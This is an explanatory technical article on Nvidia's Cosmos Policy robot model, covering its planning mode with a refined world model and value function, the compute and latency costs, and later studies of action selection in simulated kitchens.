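The network learns from the ALOHA demonstrations that a ziploc bag opens when a gripper pulls its slider. Because all the demonstrations are successful, they contain little or no evidence of what happens when the grip is too weak.

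In Kim and colleagues' example from the bag task, the basic ALOHA model failed to predict that the gripper would lose the slider. A copy trained further on rollouts predicted the resulting state more accurately, and the robot completed the task. They describe the general improvement in predictions as a qualitative observation, so it is unclear how often the refined predictions are correct.

Failing to predict a failure is especially harmful in planning. Suppose four of the eight candidate action chunks give the gripper a firm hold on the bag's slider and four give it a loose one. If the model predicts an open bag for all eight, their values differ only by noise and small differences in apparent progress, so the robot's choice is little better than random.

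The values have the same weakness, because without examples of failure they measure only progress. A robot that relied on them would favour whichever chunk seemed to get furthest in two seconds, even if the movement was hasty.

### Learning from 648 attempts

Kim and colleagues already had most of the recordings they needed from their comparison of five policies on the ALOHA robot, which had produced 505 rollouts, 101 per policy. They added 143 attempts by Cosmos Policy at the bag task because its outcomes are especially hard to predict. The arms often hide the bag from the cameras, and a difference of a millimetre can decide whether a grasp holds.

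| Task | Attempts from the comparison | Extra attempts | Total | By Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on plate | 150 | 0 | 150 | 30 |
| Shirt | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Candies in bowl | 125 | 0 | 125 | 25 |
| Candy in ziploc bag | 130 | 143 | 273 | 169 |
| Total | 505 | 143 | 648 | 244 |

If the extra attempts had the same time limit as the others, the whole set contains at most about seven hours of robot movement.

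The training program still derives the value labels from each rollout's final score. Because many rollouts failed or earned only partial credit, the labels now depend on both how well an attempt went and how much of it was left.

Nvidia's card for the refined model, *Cosmos-Policy-ALOHA-Planning-Model-Predict2-2B*, describes the scoring as automatic. Automatic scoring is easy in a simulator, where software can look up every object's position. On a real table, someone probably had to watch whether the gripper was holding the bag's corner, so a team repeating the procedure should allow for that work.

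The refinement starts from the basic ALOHA model and updates all its weights, using eight H100s. The policy gets 10% of each batch, down from half, while the world model and the value function get 45% each.

Kim and colleagues also masked the current state and the action from the value function's input, so the value depends only on the future state. This probably makes the value function more useful for planning. If it could use the action directly, it might learn to estimate the outcome from the action and make little use of the predicted future.

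### Whose failures are they?

Cosmos Policy produced only 244 of the 648 rollouts (38%). The other 404 come from π0.5, π0, OpenVLA-OFT+ and Diffusion Policy. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that the refined model learns from "on-policy data collected by the original policy". Nvidia's card more accurately attributes the rollouts to "various methods".

The mixture mostly helps the world model. A slider slips off a loose gripper the same way whichever policy controls the arm, and weaker policies provide more kinds of failure to learn from.

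The value function is more sensitive to the mixture of policies, because the value of a state depends on which policy acts from there. If one candy is in the bowl and four are on the table, Cosmos Policy would probably collect most of the rest, but OpenVLA-OFT+ averaged only about one candy per attempt. The value function's input doesn't identify the policy in control, so it tends to learn an average over all five. The five policies averaged 62 on the candy task, compared with 89.6 for Cosmos Policy alone.

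If the error lowers the values of all eight candidates by the same amount, it doesn't affect which one is chosen. It could change their ranking if some candidates lead to scenes that occurred mostly under the weaker policies. That risk is greater in the candy task, where Cosmos Policy supplied a fifth of the rollouts, than in the bag task, where it supplied 62%.

### Two copies of the network

Planning mode uses two copies of the network, which Kim and colleagues call dual deployment. The original ALOHA model proposes action chunks, and the refined copy predicts the result of each chunk and estimates the value of that result.

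The refined copy can also generate actions, but Nvidia advises using the original for this. The original's training gave more weight to acting, and the refined copy has learned to predict the outcomes of movements including the original's. If the refined copy proposed actions, they might differ from the recorded movements, and its predictions might become less reliable.

Keeping the original also makes the effect of planning easier to interpret. The eight proposals come from the same network as in direct mode, so any improvement has to come from the choice among them. But planning can't produce a movement that the original would never propose. If all eight chunks miss the slider, the robot still carries out the one rated most promising.

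### One decision, step by step

On ALOHA, each decision goes as follows:

1. The cameras and joint sensors record the current state.
2. The original model generates eight action chunks of two seconds each, starting from different random noise. Each chunk takes 10 denoising steps.
3. For each chunk, the refined model predicts the future state three times, again from different noise. Each prediction takes five denoising steps.
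4. For each of those 24 futures, the refined model estimates the value five times, at five denoising steps per estimate. This gives 15 values per chunk and 120 in all.
5. The software combines the 15 values for each chunk into one score.
6. The robot carries out all 50 steps of the chunk with the highest score, and the process starts again.

Predicting three futures accounts for uncertainty about the outcome. If the grip is borderline, one prediction may show the slider still in the gripper and another may show it loose on the bag. Repeating the value estimate five times reduces error in the estimate itself, which also starts as noise and can vary for the same future.

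Each candidate requires 10 + 3 × 5 + 15 × 5 = 100 denoising steps, three-quarters of which are used for the value estimates. The eight candidates together require 800 steps, compared with 10 for a decision in direct mode.

### When the 15 values disagree

Kim and colleagues combine the values with a rule they call the "majority mean". The software compares each value with a fixed threshold and counts it as a forecast of success or failure. It then averages only the values in the majority group.

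Suppose a chunk gets nine values of 0.8 and six values of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. Most of the values are above the threshold, which counts as a prediction of success, so the software drops the six low values and gives the chunk a score of 0.8. A plain mean would give (9 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1) / 15 = 0.52.

The rule keeps one stray estimate from lowering a good chunk's score. If fourteen values are 0.8 and one is 0, the plain mean is about 0.75, and the chunk would lose to a slightly worse one whose values were all 0.77. The majority mean stays at 0.8. Kim and colleagues say that the majority mean works better than a plain mean when the values vary widely or fall into two separate groups.

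But two separate groups may also mean that the outcome is uncertain. Suppose another chunk gets 0.75 all fifteen times. The majority mean gives a higher score, 0.8, to the chunk with nine high and six low values, although 40% of that chunk's forecasts are of failure. With the plain mean, that chunk scores only 0.52 and the steady one is chosen, which is better if the low values reflect a real chance of dropping the bag.

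The score can also jump when a single forecast changes. A chunk with eight values of 0.8 and seven of 0.1 scores 0.8, but if one of the eight changes to a failure forecast of 0.1, the chunk scores 0.1. The plain mean would fall only from 0.47 to 0.43.

The threshold also has to suit the discount factor γ, which lowers the value of moments far from the end. With an illustrative γ of 0.99, even a perfect attempt has a value above 0.5 only in its last 68 steps, which last less than three seconds. Before that, correct forecasts of success and failure would both fall below the threshold, so the vote would not separate them. With a γ of 0.999, a perfect attempt would have a value above 0.5 for about its last 27 seconds.

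Nvidia's model card describes the combination as averaging, so a developer who follows only the card could implement a plain mean. The two rules can choose different chunks from the same 120 values.

### What planning added on two hard tasks

Kim and colleagues tested planning on the candy and bag tasks, where direct mode had the most room to improve. They used only difficult starting conditions, some similar to the demonstrations and some out-of-distribution (OOD). Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points. The scores for each task come from Nvidia's card, and the first column repeats the direct-mode scores from the main test.

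| Task | Direct mode, main test | Direct mode, hard starts | Planning mode, hard starts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in bowl | 89.6 | 49 | 60 | +11 |
| Candy in ziploc bag | 85.4 | 70 | 84 | +14 |
| Average | 87.5 | 59.5 | 72 | +12.5 |

Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points over direct mode's 59.5, a 21% increase that recovered nearly a third of the points direct mode lost. The paper's introduction calls this a "12.5 percent higher task completion rate", but 12.5 is the difference in points. The gain doesn't carry over to the headline score of 93.6, which includes easier starts and two tasks that direct mode already performs almost perfectly.

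Each candy is worth 20 points, so an average of exactly 49 requires at least 20 attempts, with 49 of 100 candies in the bowl. If each mode made 20 attempts at each task, the two-task averages of two equally good methods could typically differ by up to about 10 points by chance, though partial credit probably makes that gap smaller. The result is encouraging, but the test is too small to rule out luck.

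The time limits count only movement, so planning mode also had more total time. A full-length attempt at either task has 22 chunks and takes about 152 seconds in planning mode. Direct mode could have carried out 51 chunks in that time, enough to go back for several missed candies. A comparison with equal total time would be more useful to someone deciding which mode to run.

### Do the tests overlap with the rollouts?

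The blue bag and the small orange bowl appear in the rollouts but not in the demonstrations. In the main comparison, the refined model received 50 recordings of unfamiliar candy arrangements and 30 of the blue bag.

Kim and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the planning test's starting conditions from the rollout data. If they reused some of them, the refined model had already trained on recordings of those situations, including their final scores.

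The result would still have some value, because a factory robot faces much the same bench every day, and its past attempts there are a sensible source of training data. But the test would show that planning helps in situations the robot has already attempted, with little evidence about new ones. An experiment with a third type of bag, absent from both demonstrations and rollouts, would test whether planning helps in new situations too.

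Planning mode also learned from more data, using 648 rollouts in addition to the 185 demonstrations used for direct mode. It would be useful to train the original policy further on the successful rollouts and test it in direct mode. If it also gained 12 points, a robot could benefit from the extra data without the pauses.

Outside evidence doesn't settle the question either, because *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested action selection with the released RoboCasa model and did not reproduce the refined two-copy system.

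### Scoring actions without predicting the future

A robot can also compare actions without predicting images, by using a function Q(s, a) that takes the current state s and the proposed chunk a and estimates how well the task will end. Researchers call this model-free planning because it doesn't use a world model. The method described so far is model-based planning, in which the world model predicts the future state s′ and the value function then computes V(s′).

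Kim and colleagues trained both versions on the same 648 rollouts. To train the Q(s, a) version, they masked the future state instead of the current state and the action. The version that predicts the future performed better overall on the two hard tasks. Because both versions had the same extra data, this result is better evidence that predicting the future helps than the comparison with direct mode is.

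The Cosmos Policy paper attributes the difference to the world model's knowledge of how scenes change, which lets planning work with less data. The rollouts support this argument, because a full-length attempt at the bag task yields only one final score but contains 22 consecutive chunks, each with images from before and after. The world model can learn what a movement does from each pair of images. The value function then has the easier job of telling a scene with a firmly held slider from one with a loose slider. Q(s, a) has to learn from the final scores alone which small differences in a movement lead to a slip.

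They also suspect that Q(s, a) overfits, meaning that it memorises the training examples, because its input has more dimensions. This seems less convincing, because the action chunk adds only 700 numbers to the input. Both functions already receive a set of joint readings and three compressed images, and the images alone contain about 37,600 numbers.

The model-free version could be much faster. If it kept 10 denoising steps for the action and made five value estimates at five steps each, a candidate would need 35 steps instead of 100. It scored lower here, but that might change for a robot that records thousands of attempts, because Q(s, a) might become more accurate with more data.

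### The cost in time and memory

Planning makes the robot much slower. In the table, the processor counts and pauses come from the paper by Kim and colleagues, and the memory figures come from their developer recipe. The other entries follow from these.

| | Direct mode | Planning mode |
|---|---|---|
| H100 processors | 1 | 8 |
| Memory per processor | 6.0 GB | 10.0 GB |
| Pause before each two-second chunk | 0.95 s | 4.9 s |
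| Share of the time spent moving | 68% | 29% |
| Time between camera images used | 2.95 s | 6.9 s |
| Full-length bag attempt | 65 s | 152 s |
| Processor time per chunk | 0.95 s | 39 s |

The second copy of the network explains the extra memory. Each copy has 1.96 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it takes up 3.9 gigabytes, almost exactly the difference in memory use between the two modes. All eight processors need both copies because each generates a candidate and then evaluates it.

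If a single H100 evaluated the candidates one after another at the same speed, the robot would wait about 39 seconds before every two seconds of movement. A full-length attempt at the bag task would then last over 14 minutes. Such delays may be acceptable in a laboratory test, but hardly in regular work.

Many planning systems carry out only the beginning of a plan, then take new measurements and replan, a method known as receding-horizon control. Kim and colleagues chose not to do this, to save computation. Replanning after every second of movement would double the number of decisions and lengthen the bag attempt from two and a half minutes to more than four.

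### Moving objects and people nearby

A five-second pause does little harm when nothing moves except the robot, because an object such as a candy on a table stays where it is. Kim and colleagues report that the delay did not prevent the robot from doing its tasks, but they expect difficulties with tasks that involve motion and with walking robots.

Objects can move between the camera image and the start of the arm's movement. A candy rolling across the table at five centimetres a second would travel about five centimetres in that time in direct mode, and about 25 in planning mode. The world model doesn't account for this delay, because it predicts the scene two seconds after the image, as if the arm started at once. In planning mode, the image is 6.9 seconds old by the time the chunk ends. All eight candidates are based on the same outdated image, so choosing carefully among them doesn't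 help.

The same delay matters when people are near the robot. If someone reaches for the bowl one second after the cameras record the scene, the hand is missing from every predicted future. The robot stands still for almost four more seconds, so it may look finished, and then moves without taking a new image until the chunk ends. In direct mode, the robot goes about three seconds without a new image instead of seven.

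A high value does not mean that a movement is safe for people. The final scores reward only stages of the task, such as opening the bag or placing the candy, and none of the training labels cover avoiding a person's arm or hand. In its model card, Nvidia recommends planning when avoiding errors is critical, but its example of an error is losing grip on an object.

Anyone working near the robot therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on Cosmos Policy, such as a barrier or a separate sensor that stops the arms at once. In its card for the basic ALOHA model, Nvidia tells users to use proper safety measures whenever the model controls a real robot.

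### Could planning be faster or look further ahead?

In RoboCasa, direct mode did almost as well with a single denoising step, taking 0.16 seconds per chunk. Using one step throughout planning mode would reduce the work per candidate from 100 steps to 19, with one for the action, three for the futures and 15 for the values.

The RoboCasa result doesn't show that this would work. Direct mode discards the predicted future, so a poor prediction does little harm in that mode. Planning requires distinguishing a firm grip from a loose one in the predicted state, and a single step may leave out that detail. RoboCasa is also a simulation, and its 24 tasks don't include the ziploc bag task. Reducing only the value estimates to one step might be safer, because it would leave the predicted images as they are. It would still cut the total from 100 steps to 40, since the value estimates account for most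 of the steps.

Kim and colleagues name two limitations of planning, its slow speed and its need for many rollouts. The 648 rollouts are three and a half times the number of original demonstrations. Nobody has to steer the robot during a rollout, but someone still has to refill the bag, put the candies back and watch for trouble. The released planning model covers only ALOHA, so a team with a different robot would have to collect its own rollouts and do its own refinement. Kim and colleagues' developer recipe leaves out planning for simplicity and refers readers to the paper.

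The search also goes only one chunk deep. It compares states two seconds ahead and relies on the value function for everything after that. If a grip looks secure at two seconds but will fail at four, the robot can detect the problem only through the value estimate. Kim and colleagues suggest predicting further ahead and searching several chunks deep. With eight follow-up chunks for each of the eight candidates, the robot would have 64 four-second paths to compare. It would have to generate the follow-up chunks from predicted images, so a mistake in the first prediction, such as showing a slider in the gripper when it isn't there, would affect everything planned after it.

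## Can it recognise the better action in its own predictions?

Planning mode helps only if the model gives higher values to better action chunks. This is harder than judging whether a task is going well, because the candidate chunks all start from the same scene and may differ by only a few millimetres of hand movement.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and two other universities tested this in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens for *Beyond Visual Quality*, a paper published in September 2026 and supported by an Nvidia academic grant. They argue that choosing among candidate actions works only if some succeed where others fail, the predicted images show the difference, and the score ranks the successful ones higher.

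With the ziploc bag, selection fails if the model predicts an open bag for both firm and loose grips. Selection also makes no difference if all eight candidate grips would hold. Even if the predicted images show the slips, a score that favours sharp images may still rank a bad grip above a good one.

### Testing every candidate from the same moment

A real robot can't try one action chunk, undo it and try another, but a simulator can return to a saved state. The researchers used this to find out how each candidate would have ended:

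1. They saved the simulator's state just before the robot chose an action.
2. Cosmos Policy generated 16 candidate chunks, each with its own predicted images and value.
3. For each candidate, they restored the saved state, carried out the first 16 of the chunk's 32 steps, and let Cosmos Policy finish the attempt in direct mode.
4. They recorded whether the attempt succeeded.

They did this for the first four decisions in three attempts at each of four tasks, or 48 decisions in all. Choosing a candidate at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing with knowledge of the results would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. A robot can't know the results before it acts, but 79.2% is the highest success rate that a practical score could reach with the same candidates.

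The gap of 10.3 points comes from only six of the 48 moments. At 32 moments all 16 candidates succeeded, and at 10 they all failed. At the other six, 17 of the 96 candidates succeeded, so choosing perfectly would succeed all six times and choosing at random about once. Four of these six moments come from a single attempt at turning off a stove, and without that attempt the gap shrinks to 4.0 points.

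The researchers then ranked the same candidates with three practical scores. The first was the model's own value, and the second was how similar the predicted image was to the current one. For the third, they showed both images to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and asked whether the task looked more complete in the predicted image.

None of the three scores did better than random choice. At the six moments where the choice mattered, the model's value and the vision-language model never picked a successful candidate, and image similarity did so once. These results give no sign that the scores help, though six moments are too few to show that they are worse than chance.

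The first test may have put the scores at a disadvantage, because the predicted image shows the scene after all 32 steps and the robot carried out only 16. So the researchers ran a second test with full 32-step chunks, at 64 moments from the early, middle and late parts of attempts.

| Way of choosing among 16 candidates | Half chunks, 48 moments | Full chunks, 64 moments |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
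| Model's own value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity to the current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Vision-language model | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Perfect choice | 79.2% | 59.4% |

With full chunks, the choice mattered at 13 moments, spread across all four tasks. Choosing by the model's value did slightly better than choosing at random, by about one extra success in 64. That lead also depends on how a tie between candidates at one moment is broken. Breaking ties at random instead of taking the first candidate lowers the result from 51.6% to 50.3%.

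### How much of the gap is luck?

Perfect choice may overstate how much selection can help, because each candidate was run to the end only once. Cosmos Policy generates every later chunk from random noise, so the same candidate could succeed on one try and fail on the next. If 16 candidates each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Perfect choice would then seem to raise success from 20% to 97%, even though no candidate was better than the others.

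In the September study, all 16 candidates at a given moment shared the same random seeds for the rest of the attempt. This doesn't remove the luck, because a tiny difference in the first movement changes the images the network receives later.

In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of luck. They repeated the same-moment test on three RoboCasa tasks and found a similar gap of 12.3 points. They then ran four more endings for each candidate at a sample of the moments, so they could choose the candidate that did best in three and check it on the fourth.

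The candidates chosen using three endings beat random choice by only 0.9 points on the fourth, whereas perfect choice based on single endings had appeared to gain 10.2. Three endings measure a candidate's quality only roughly, so the true gain available may be larger than 0.9 points. On LIBERO-Plus, Gao and colleagues ran 17 endings per candidate and estimated that real differences between candidates made up 24% to 52% of the 7.9-point gap, or about two to four points.

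The practical scores in the September study therefore probably missed much less than the 10-point gap suggests. But each figure covers only one decision, and a robot makes many in an attempt, so small gains could add up.

### Candidates that barely differ

Cosmos Policy can represent several different ways to do a task, but the candidate actions it generates in RoboCasa are usually almost the same. Gao and colleagues found that after 16 steps, the candidates' hand positions were typically only 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres apart. The predictions were also alike in *Beyond Visual Quality*, where the images differed by an average of 0.60% in pixel error and the values typically varied by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

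More varied movements didn't automatically help. When the researchers picked the four or eight most different chunks out of 32, a perfect choice among them did no better than a perfect choice among the first four or eight. Changing the number of denoising steps or the strength of the starting noise hardly made the chunks more varied.

Gao and colleagues created larger differences by shifting the hand's path about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres in each of six directions. On the task of turning on a stove, choosing the best of the original chunk and its six 5-centimetre shifts raised success by 16 points over the original, even when they checked the choice on a fresh ending. Most of the gain came from moments when the original chunk was likely to fail.

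Shifting the path also makes selection riskier. In RoboCasa, the average chunk with a 10-centimetre shift did 7 to 14 points worse than the original. When Gao and colleagues chose among such chunks on LIBERO-Plus by the model's predicted value, success fell by 9.6 points, about as much as when they chose at random. Adding more varied candidates without a better way to score them can therefore make the robot worse.

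### Is the prediction or the score at fault?

When a score fails to identify a successful candidate, either the predicted image didn't show the difference or the score didn't reflect it. The September study couldn't distinguish these cases because the researchers had not saved the real images that followed each candidate.

Gao and colleagues compared predicted and real futures. They trained a linear formula to rank candidates using the numbers inside the network's last block, at the positions that hold the future images. They tested it on the shifted chunks, where the outcomes differed, and measured the correlation between its ranking and the candidates' success rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

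| What ranked the shifted chunks in RoboCasa | Average correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Formula reading the predicted future | 0.19 |
| Formula reading the real future | 0.15 |
| Model's own value | 0.01 |

The predicted future was about as informative as the real one, so the score seems to be the weaker part. But the correlation is low in both cases. Two seconds or less after a choice, it is often unclear how the attempt will end. On the stove task with 2-centimetre shifts, for example, the choice affected success, but neither the real nor the predicted images showed which candidates would do better.

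The value's failure to rank candidates that started from the same state is more surprising because Gao and colleagues had already refined it on 1,200 rollouts, following the procedure of Kim and colleagues. Refinement made it much better at judging situations. Given one state that led to success and one that led to failure, the released value ordered them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the refined value did so up to 90% of the time.

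This makes sense given how the model learns to predict value. Its training examples come from many different moments, and their labels vary mostly with how far along the task is and whether the robot has already made a serious mistake. A network can do well on those examples by learning to recognise a dropped mug, while getting little practice at telling which of several similar reaches will drop it. Gao and colleagues suggest training next on pairs of candidate actions from the same state, which would target that skill directly.

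### Scores in complete attempts

The tests above change one decision at a time. The September study also used each score to choose among four candidates at every decision. This test covered 50 attempts per score at each of RoboCasa's 24 tasks, or 100 for the model's own value, which was run twice.

Choosing by the model's value gave a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for a single candidate. The range for the difference was −1.5 to +3.2 points, so the test doesn't establish a gain, though a modest one is still possible. On LIBERO, where there is little room to improve, choosing by value left success almost unchanged, at 98.00% instead of 98.05%.

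They tried 16 other scores, including measures of sharpness, aesthetic quality and physical plausibility. The best, which measures how steady the background stays, reached 66.7%. Four scores that used a vision-language model to judge progress or control ranged from 64.7% to 65.6%, and VideoPhy, which judges whether a video obeys physics, came last with 64.3%. None of these scores differed enough from the single candidate to rule out chance.

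Three further scores gave every candidate the same number, so the robot always used the first candidate. It reached 65.8% to 66.0% with these scores, higher than with 12 of the 17 scores that differed between candidates. The sharpness or attractiveness of an image is evidently a poor guide to whether the gripper will reach the right object.

This isn't a fair test of everything a vision-language model could do. Cosmos Policy predicts only one future moment, so scores designed for video had no real motion to measure. One vision-language score tied all four candidates in 79% of decisions, and another in 60%. The judge was also a small model, with four billion parameters. A stronger one might detect more differences, but it couldn't detect any that are missing from the predicted image.

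### Other ways to choose

Several groups have proposed other scores. Two of them tested theirs on Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa in May and July 2026, before the September study, without retraining the model.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, averaged the predicted futures of eight candidates and picked the candidate whose future was closest to the average. Averaging should partly cancel out individual prediction errors. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3%, while choosing by the model's predicted value gave 67.4%. With 1,200 attempts per method, two equally good methods could typically differ by about two points by chance, so neither gain is convincing.

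Choosing by agreement, which favours the most typical future, would also tend to select failing candidates at the moments that matter most. In the September study's six mixed moments, more than four-fifths of the candidates failed. Gao and colleagues tested a related method that picks the most typical action chunk, and it gave no reliable gain.

Ruan and colleagues also found that accurate predictions don't always mean the robot is succeeding. Predictions usually matched reality better in successful attempts than in failed ones, but when the robot got stuck and the scene stopped changing, the future became easy to predict. Scoring by accuracy could therefore favour a robot that does nothing.

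*Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification* (Zhao, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the predicted camera views are consistent with each other. A separate model estimates depth from the predicted images of a fixed camera and the wrist camera. If the two views place the same surface at different distances, the predicted scene is impossible, so the candidate gets a worse score.

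With eight candidates, this raised success in RoboCasa from 66.3% to 68.4%. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.6 to 7.3 points, so the evidence is stronger than for the other scores, though the gain may be very small. On LIBERO's long tasks, success rose from 97.5% to 99.3%.

| Test on Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa | Candidates | No selection | Model's own value | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
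| *Beyond Visual Quality* | 4 | 65.9% | 66.8% | Steady background: 66.7% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 | 66.6% | 67.4% | Agreement among futures: 67.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 66.3% | 66.1% | Fit between camera views: 68.4% |

Across the three studies, the value changed success by −0.2 to +0.9 points. This is fairly consistent evidence that the released value adds little or nothing in RoboCasa.

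More candidates didn't always help. With 16 instead of eight, the camera-view method's result fell slightly to 68.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that the depth check sometimes gave very different scores to images that looked almost the same. With more candidates, one is more likely to get a good score by mistake. Such errors accounted for 12% of choices with eight candidates and 32% with 16.

They also made selection faster by first checking whether the movement in the predicted image matched the planned movement of the arm. The system generated extra candidates only when the two disagreed, which happened in about a quarter of decisions. This kept success at 67.9% and cut the average time per decision from 3.65 to 1.29 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds without selection.

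The largest gain on Cosmos Policy came from the shifted paths. Gao and colleagues built a selector that first estimates whether the original chunk is likely to fail. If so, it compares 12 shifted versions and uses the most promising one. Otherwise, the robot carries out the original. They tested it on two kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus:

| Test | Without selector | With selector |
|---|---|---|
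| Both kinds of change | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Starting pose only | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Layout only | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| Starting pose, tasks absent from the selector's training | 62.6% | 69.8% |

The gain comes entirely from unusual starting poses, which were also Cosmos Policy's main weakness in earlier tests. The gain carried over to tasks that the selector had not trained on. But training the selector took about 30,000 simulated endings, and collecting endings is much harder on a real robot, which can't return to an exact earlier state.

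It is also unclear how much the selector depends on the predicted future. In a separate check, a version that ranked the shifts using only the current scene and the direction of each shift gained 1.9 points per decision, compared with 2.5 for the full version, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from learning when and how to correct the robot's path, which doesn't require predicting the result.

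Selection may help more in models whose candidates vary more. LingBot-VA, which generates the future before the action, produced candidates about three times as varied as Cosmos Policy's by the measure in *Beyond Visual Quality*, though on a different benchmark. In *World-Coherent Decoding*, Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026) raised LingBot-VA's success rate in randomised RoboTwin scenes from 55.8% to 60.9%. Their method learns during use by comparing each chosen prediction with what happened.

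### Why did planning help on the real robot?

The small gains in RoboCasa don't contradict the 12.5 points that Kim and colleagues gained from planning on the ALOHA robot, because the tests were very different. The September study used the value as released, with one estimate per candidate, whereas planning mode on ALOHA used a model refined on 648 rollouts and combined 15 estimates per candidate. The tasks also differed, and ALOHA's scores gave partial credit.

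Kim and colleagues favour refinement as the explanation, since they found rollouts critical for planning. Gao and colleagues' results weaken that explanation somewhat. Their value predictions were also learned from rollouts, and from more of them, yet choosing actions by predicted value gained only 0.6 points at a single decision in RoboCasa. Refinement may still matter more on ALOHA, where the rollouts covered just four tasks and many were attempts at the bag task.

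The ALOHA tasks may also have offered better choices, with several candies to reach for and a bag that slips from a loose grip. Kim and colleagues also used difficult starting conditions, in which direct mode often failed, and Gao and colleagues found the most to gain in such situations. The ALOHA test was also small enough that luck could explain some or all of the gain.

An experiment on ALOHA could separate these explanations. Starting from conditions that don't appear in the rollouts, the robot would attempt the candy and bag tasks in three ways: in direct mode, with the original model choosing among eight candidates, and with the refined model doing the same. Direct mode already serves as the random choice, because it uses one chunk from the same policy. The two versions that choose among candidates would use the same number of predictions and value estimates.

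If only the refined model beat direct mode, the rollouts would be the likely cause of the gain. If both models beat it by a similar amount, the tasks would be the better explanation, because even the unrefined model's value predictions could be used to pick good actions in them. If neither beat it, the original 12.5-point gain was probably due to luck or depended on familiar starting conditions. The test would need many more attempts than the original one.

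## How does it differ from other robot models built on video?

Cosmos Policy starts from a pretrained video model, generates actions without a separate module, predicts a single future moment and estimates value. Each of the other models in the table has only one or two of these four features.

| Model | Starts from a pretrained video model | How it produces actions | Future it predicts | Estimates value |
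|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Policy | Yes | In a separate module | Video | No |
| UVA and UWM | No | Together with future frames | Video | No |
| Cosmos Policy | Yes | Together with future images, in the video model's own frames | One moment | Yes |
| DreamZero | Yes | Together with the video | Video | No |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | In turn with the video | Video | No |
| Cosmos 3 robot policies | Yes | Together with the video, through added action layers | Video | No |

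### Earlier designs

Video Policy adapts a pretrained video model to robot recordings, then trains a separate module that turns the generated frames into movements. If the task is to put a candy in a bowl, the video model generates frames of the gripper closing around the candy, and the action module predicts the movements that would produce them. Kim and colleagues object that such designs often need several training stages and new components. Latent frame injection lets Cosmos Policy train in one stage without new components, although planning mode adds a second stage.

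One advantage of separating video from actions is that the video part can learn from recordings that contain no action data, such as internet videos. Kim and colleagues say earlier models used such recordings to learn new tasks from few demonstrations, but they trained Cosmos Policy only on recordings with known actions. This could be a significant disadvantage, since Zhou and colleagues found that videos without action data can greatly improve success on unpractised tasks.

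UVA and UWM avoid the extra stages by training one model to predict future frames and actions together. Kim and colleagues object that the two models' custom networks can't start from a pretrained video model. Yihuai Gao and Shuran Song worked on both UVA and Cosmos Policy, which keeps UVA's joint prediction and adds pretrained weights. UVA and Cosmos Policy also differ in other ways, so the best evidence that those weights help is the earlier test of Cosmos Policy with random starting weights.

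### One moment or a whole video

DreamZero, which Nvidia presented in February 2026, generates a stretch of video and the matching actions together. The design study *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* classes it as "joint" for this reason and puts Cosmos Policy in a "bidirectional" group, in which video and actions inform each other. The distinction is slight, because Cosmos Policy also denoises its images and actions together.

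A bigger difference is that Kim and colleagues adapted Cosmos Policy to one robot and a fixed set of tasks, while DreamZero is meant for tasks and places that its training data didn't cover. Nvidia argues that a VLA often needs near-identical demonstrations of the same task, while a model that predicts video can learn from any recording of objects being pushed, grasped or dropped.

LingBot-VA puts video and actions in a single sequence ordered in time. It generates the next frames, then the actions that lead to them, and repeats. LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy both average 98.5% on the standard LIBERO benchmark, but only LingBot-VA had earlier training on robot data, so the scores don't show which design is better.

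Predicting only one moment saves computation, but the prediction leaves out anything that happens during the movement and leaves no trace. If the arm brushes someone's sleeve halfway through a two-second chunk, the final image may look normal. A predicted video could show the contact, although the robot would still need a way to recognise it as a problem.

### Other uses of value

Planning with a learned model of the world goes back at least to Dyna, a method from 1991. Among recent robot systems that evaluate outcomes, SAILOR searches for better actions using separate world and reward models, and Latent Policy Steering trains a separate value function to steer a policy towards more promising states. Cosmos Policy instead uses one network design for the policy, the world model and the value function, and it starts from a pretrained video model.

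A value estimate can also improve a policy during training, which adds no delay when the robot acts. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey, describes RECAP, a method that does this for VLAs. It trains a value function on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. The policy then learns from labels that show how much better or worse than expected each recorded action turned out. On the hardest of the tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate.

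This may suit Cosmos Policy better than planning does, because training on labelled recordings doesn't require the value to rank nearly identical movements. Ranking such movements was the value's main weakness in the RoboCasa tests.

### What Nvidia built next

Nvidia released Cosmos 3 on 31 May 2026 and described it in a technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026). Earlier Cosmos releases used separate models for generating scenes and for understanding them, according to Nvidia's introduction for developers. Cosmos 3 handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one model.

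It has two networks that run side by side. The "reasoner" takes in text and images and writes text one token at a time. The "generator" produces images, video, sound and actions by removing noise. In every layer, the generator can use the reasoner's computations, but not the reverse.

In the 16- and 64-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos 3, both networks start from Qwen3-VL, a model pretrained on images and text. Nvidia then trained the generator extensively on images, video and sound before adding actions to its training. Because Cosmos 3 has the pretraining of both a VLA and a video-based policy, its results can't show which kind is better for robots.

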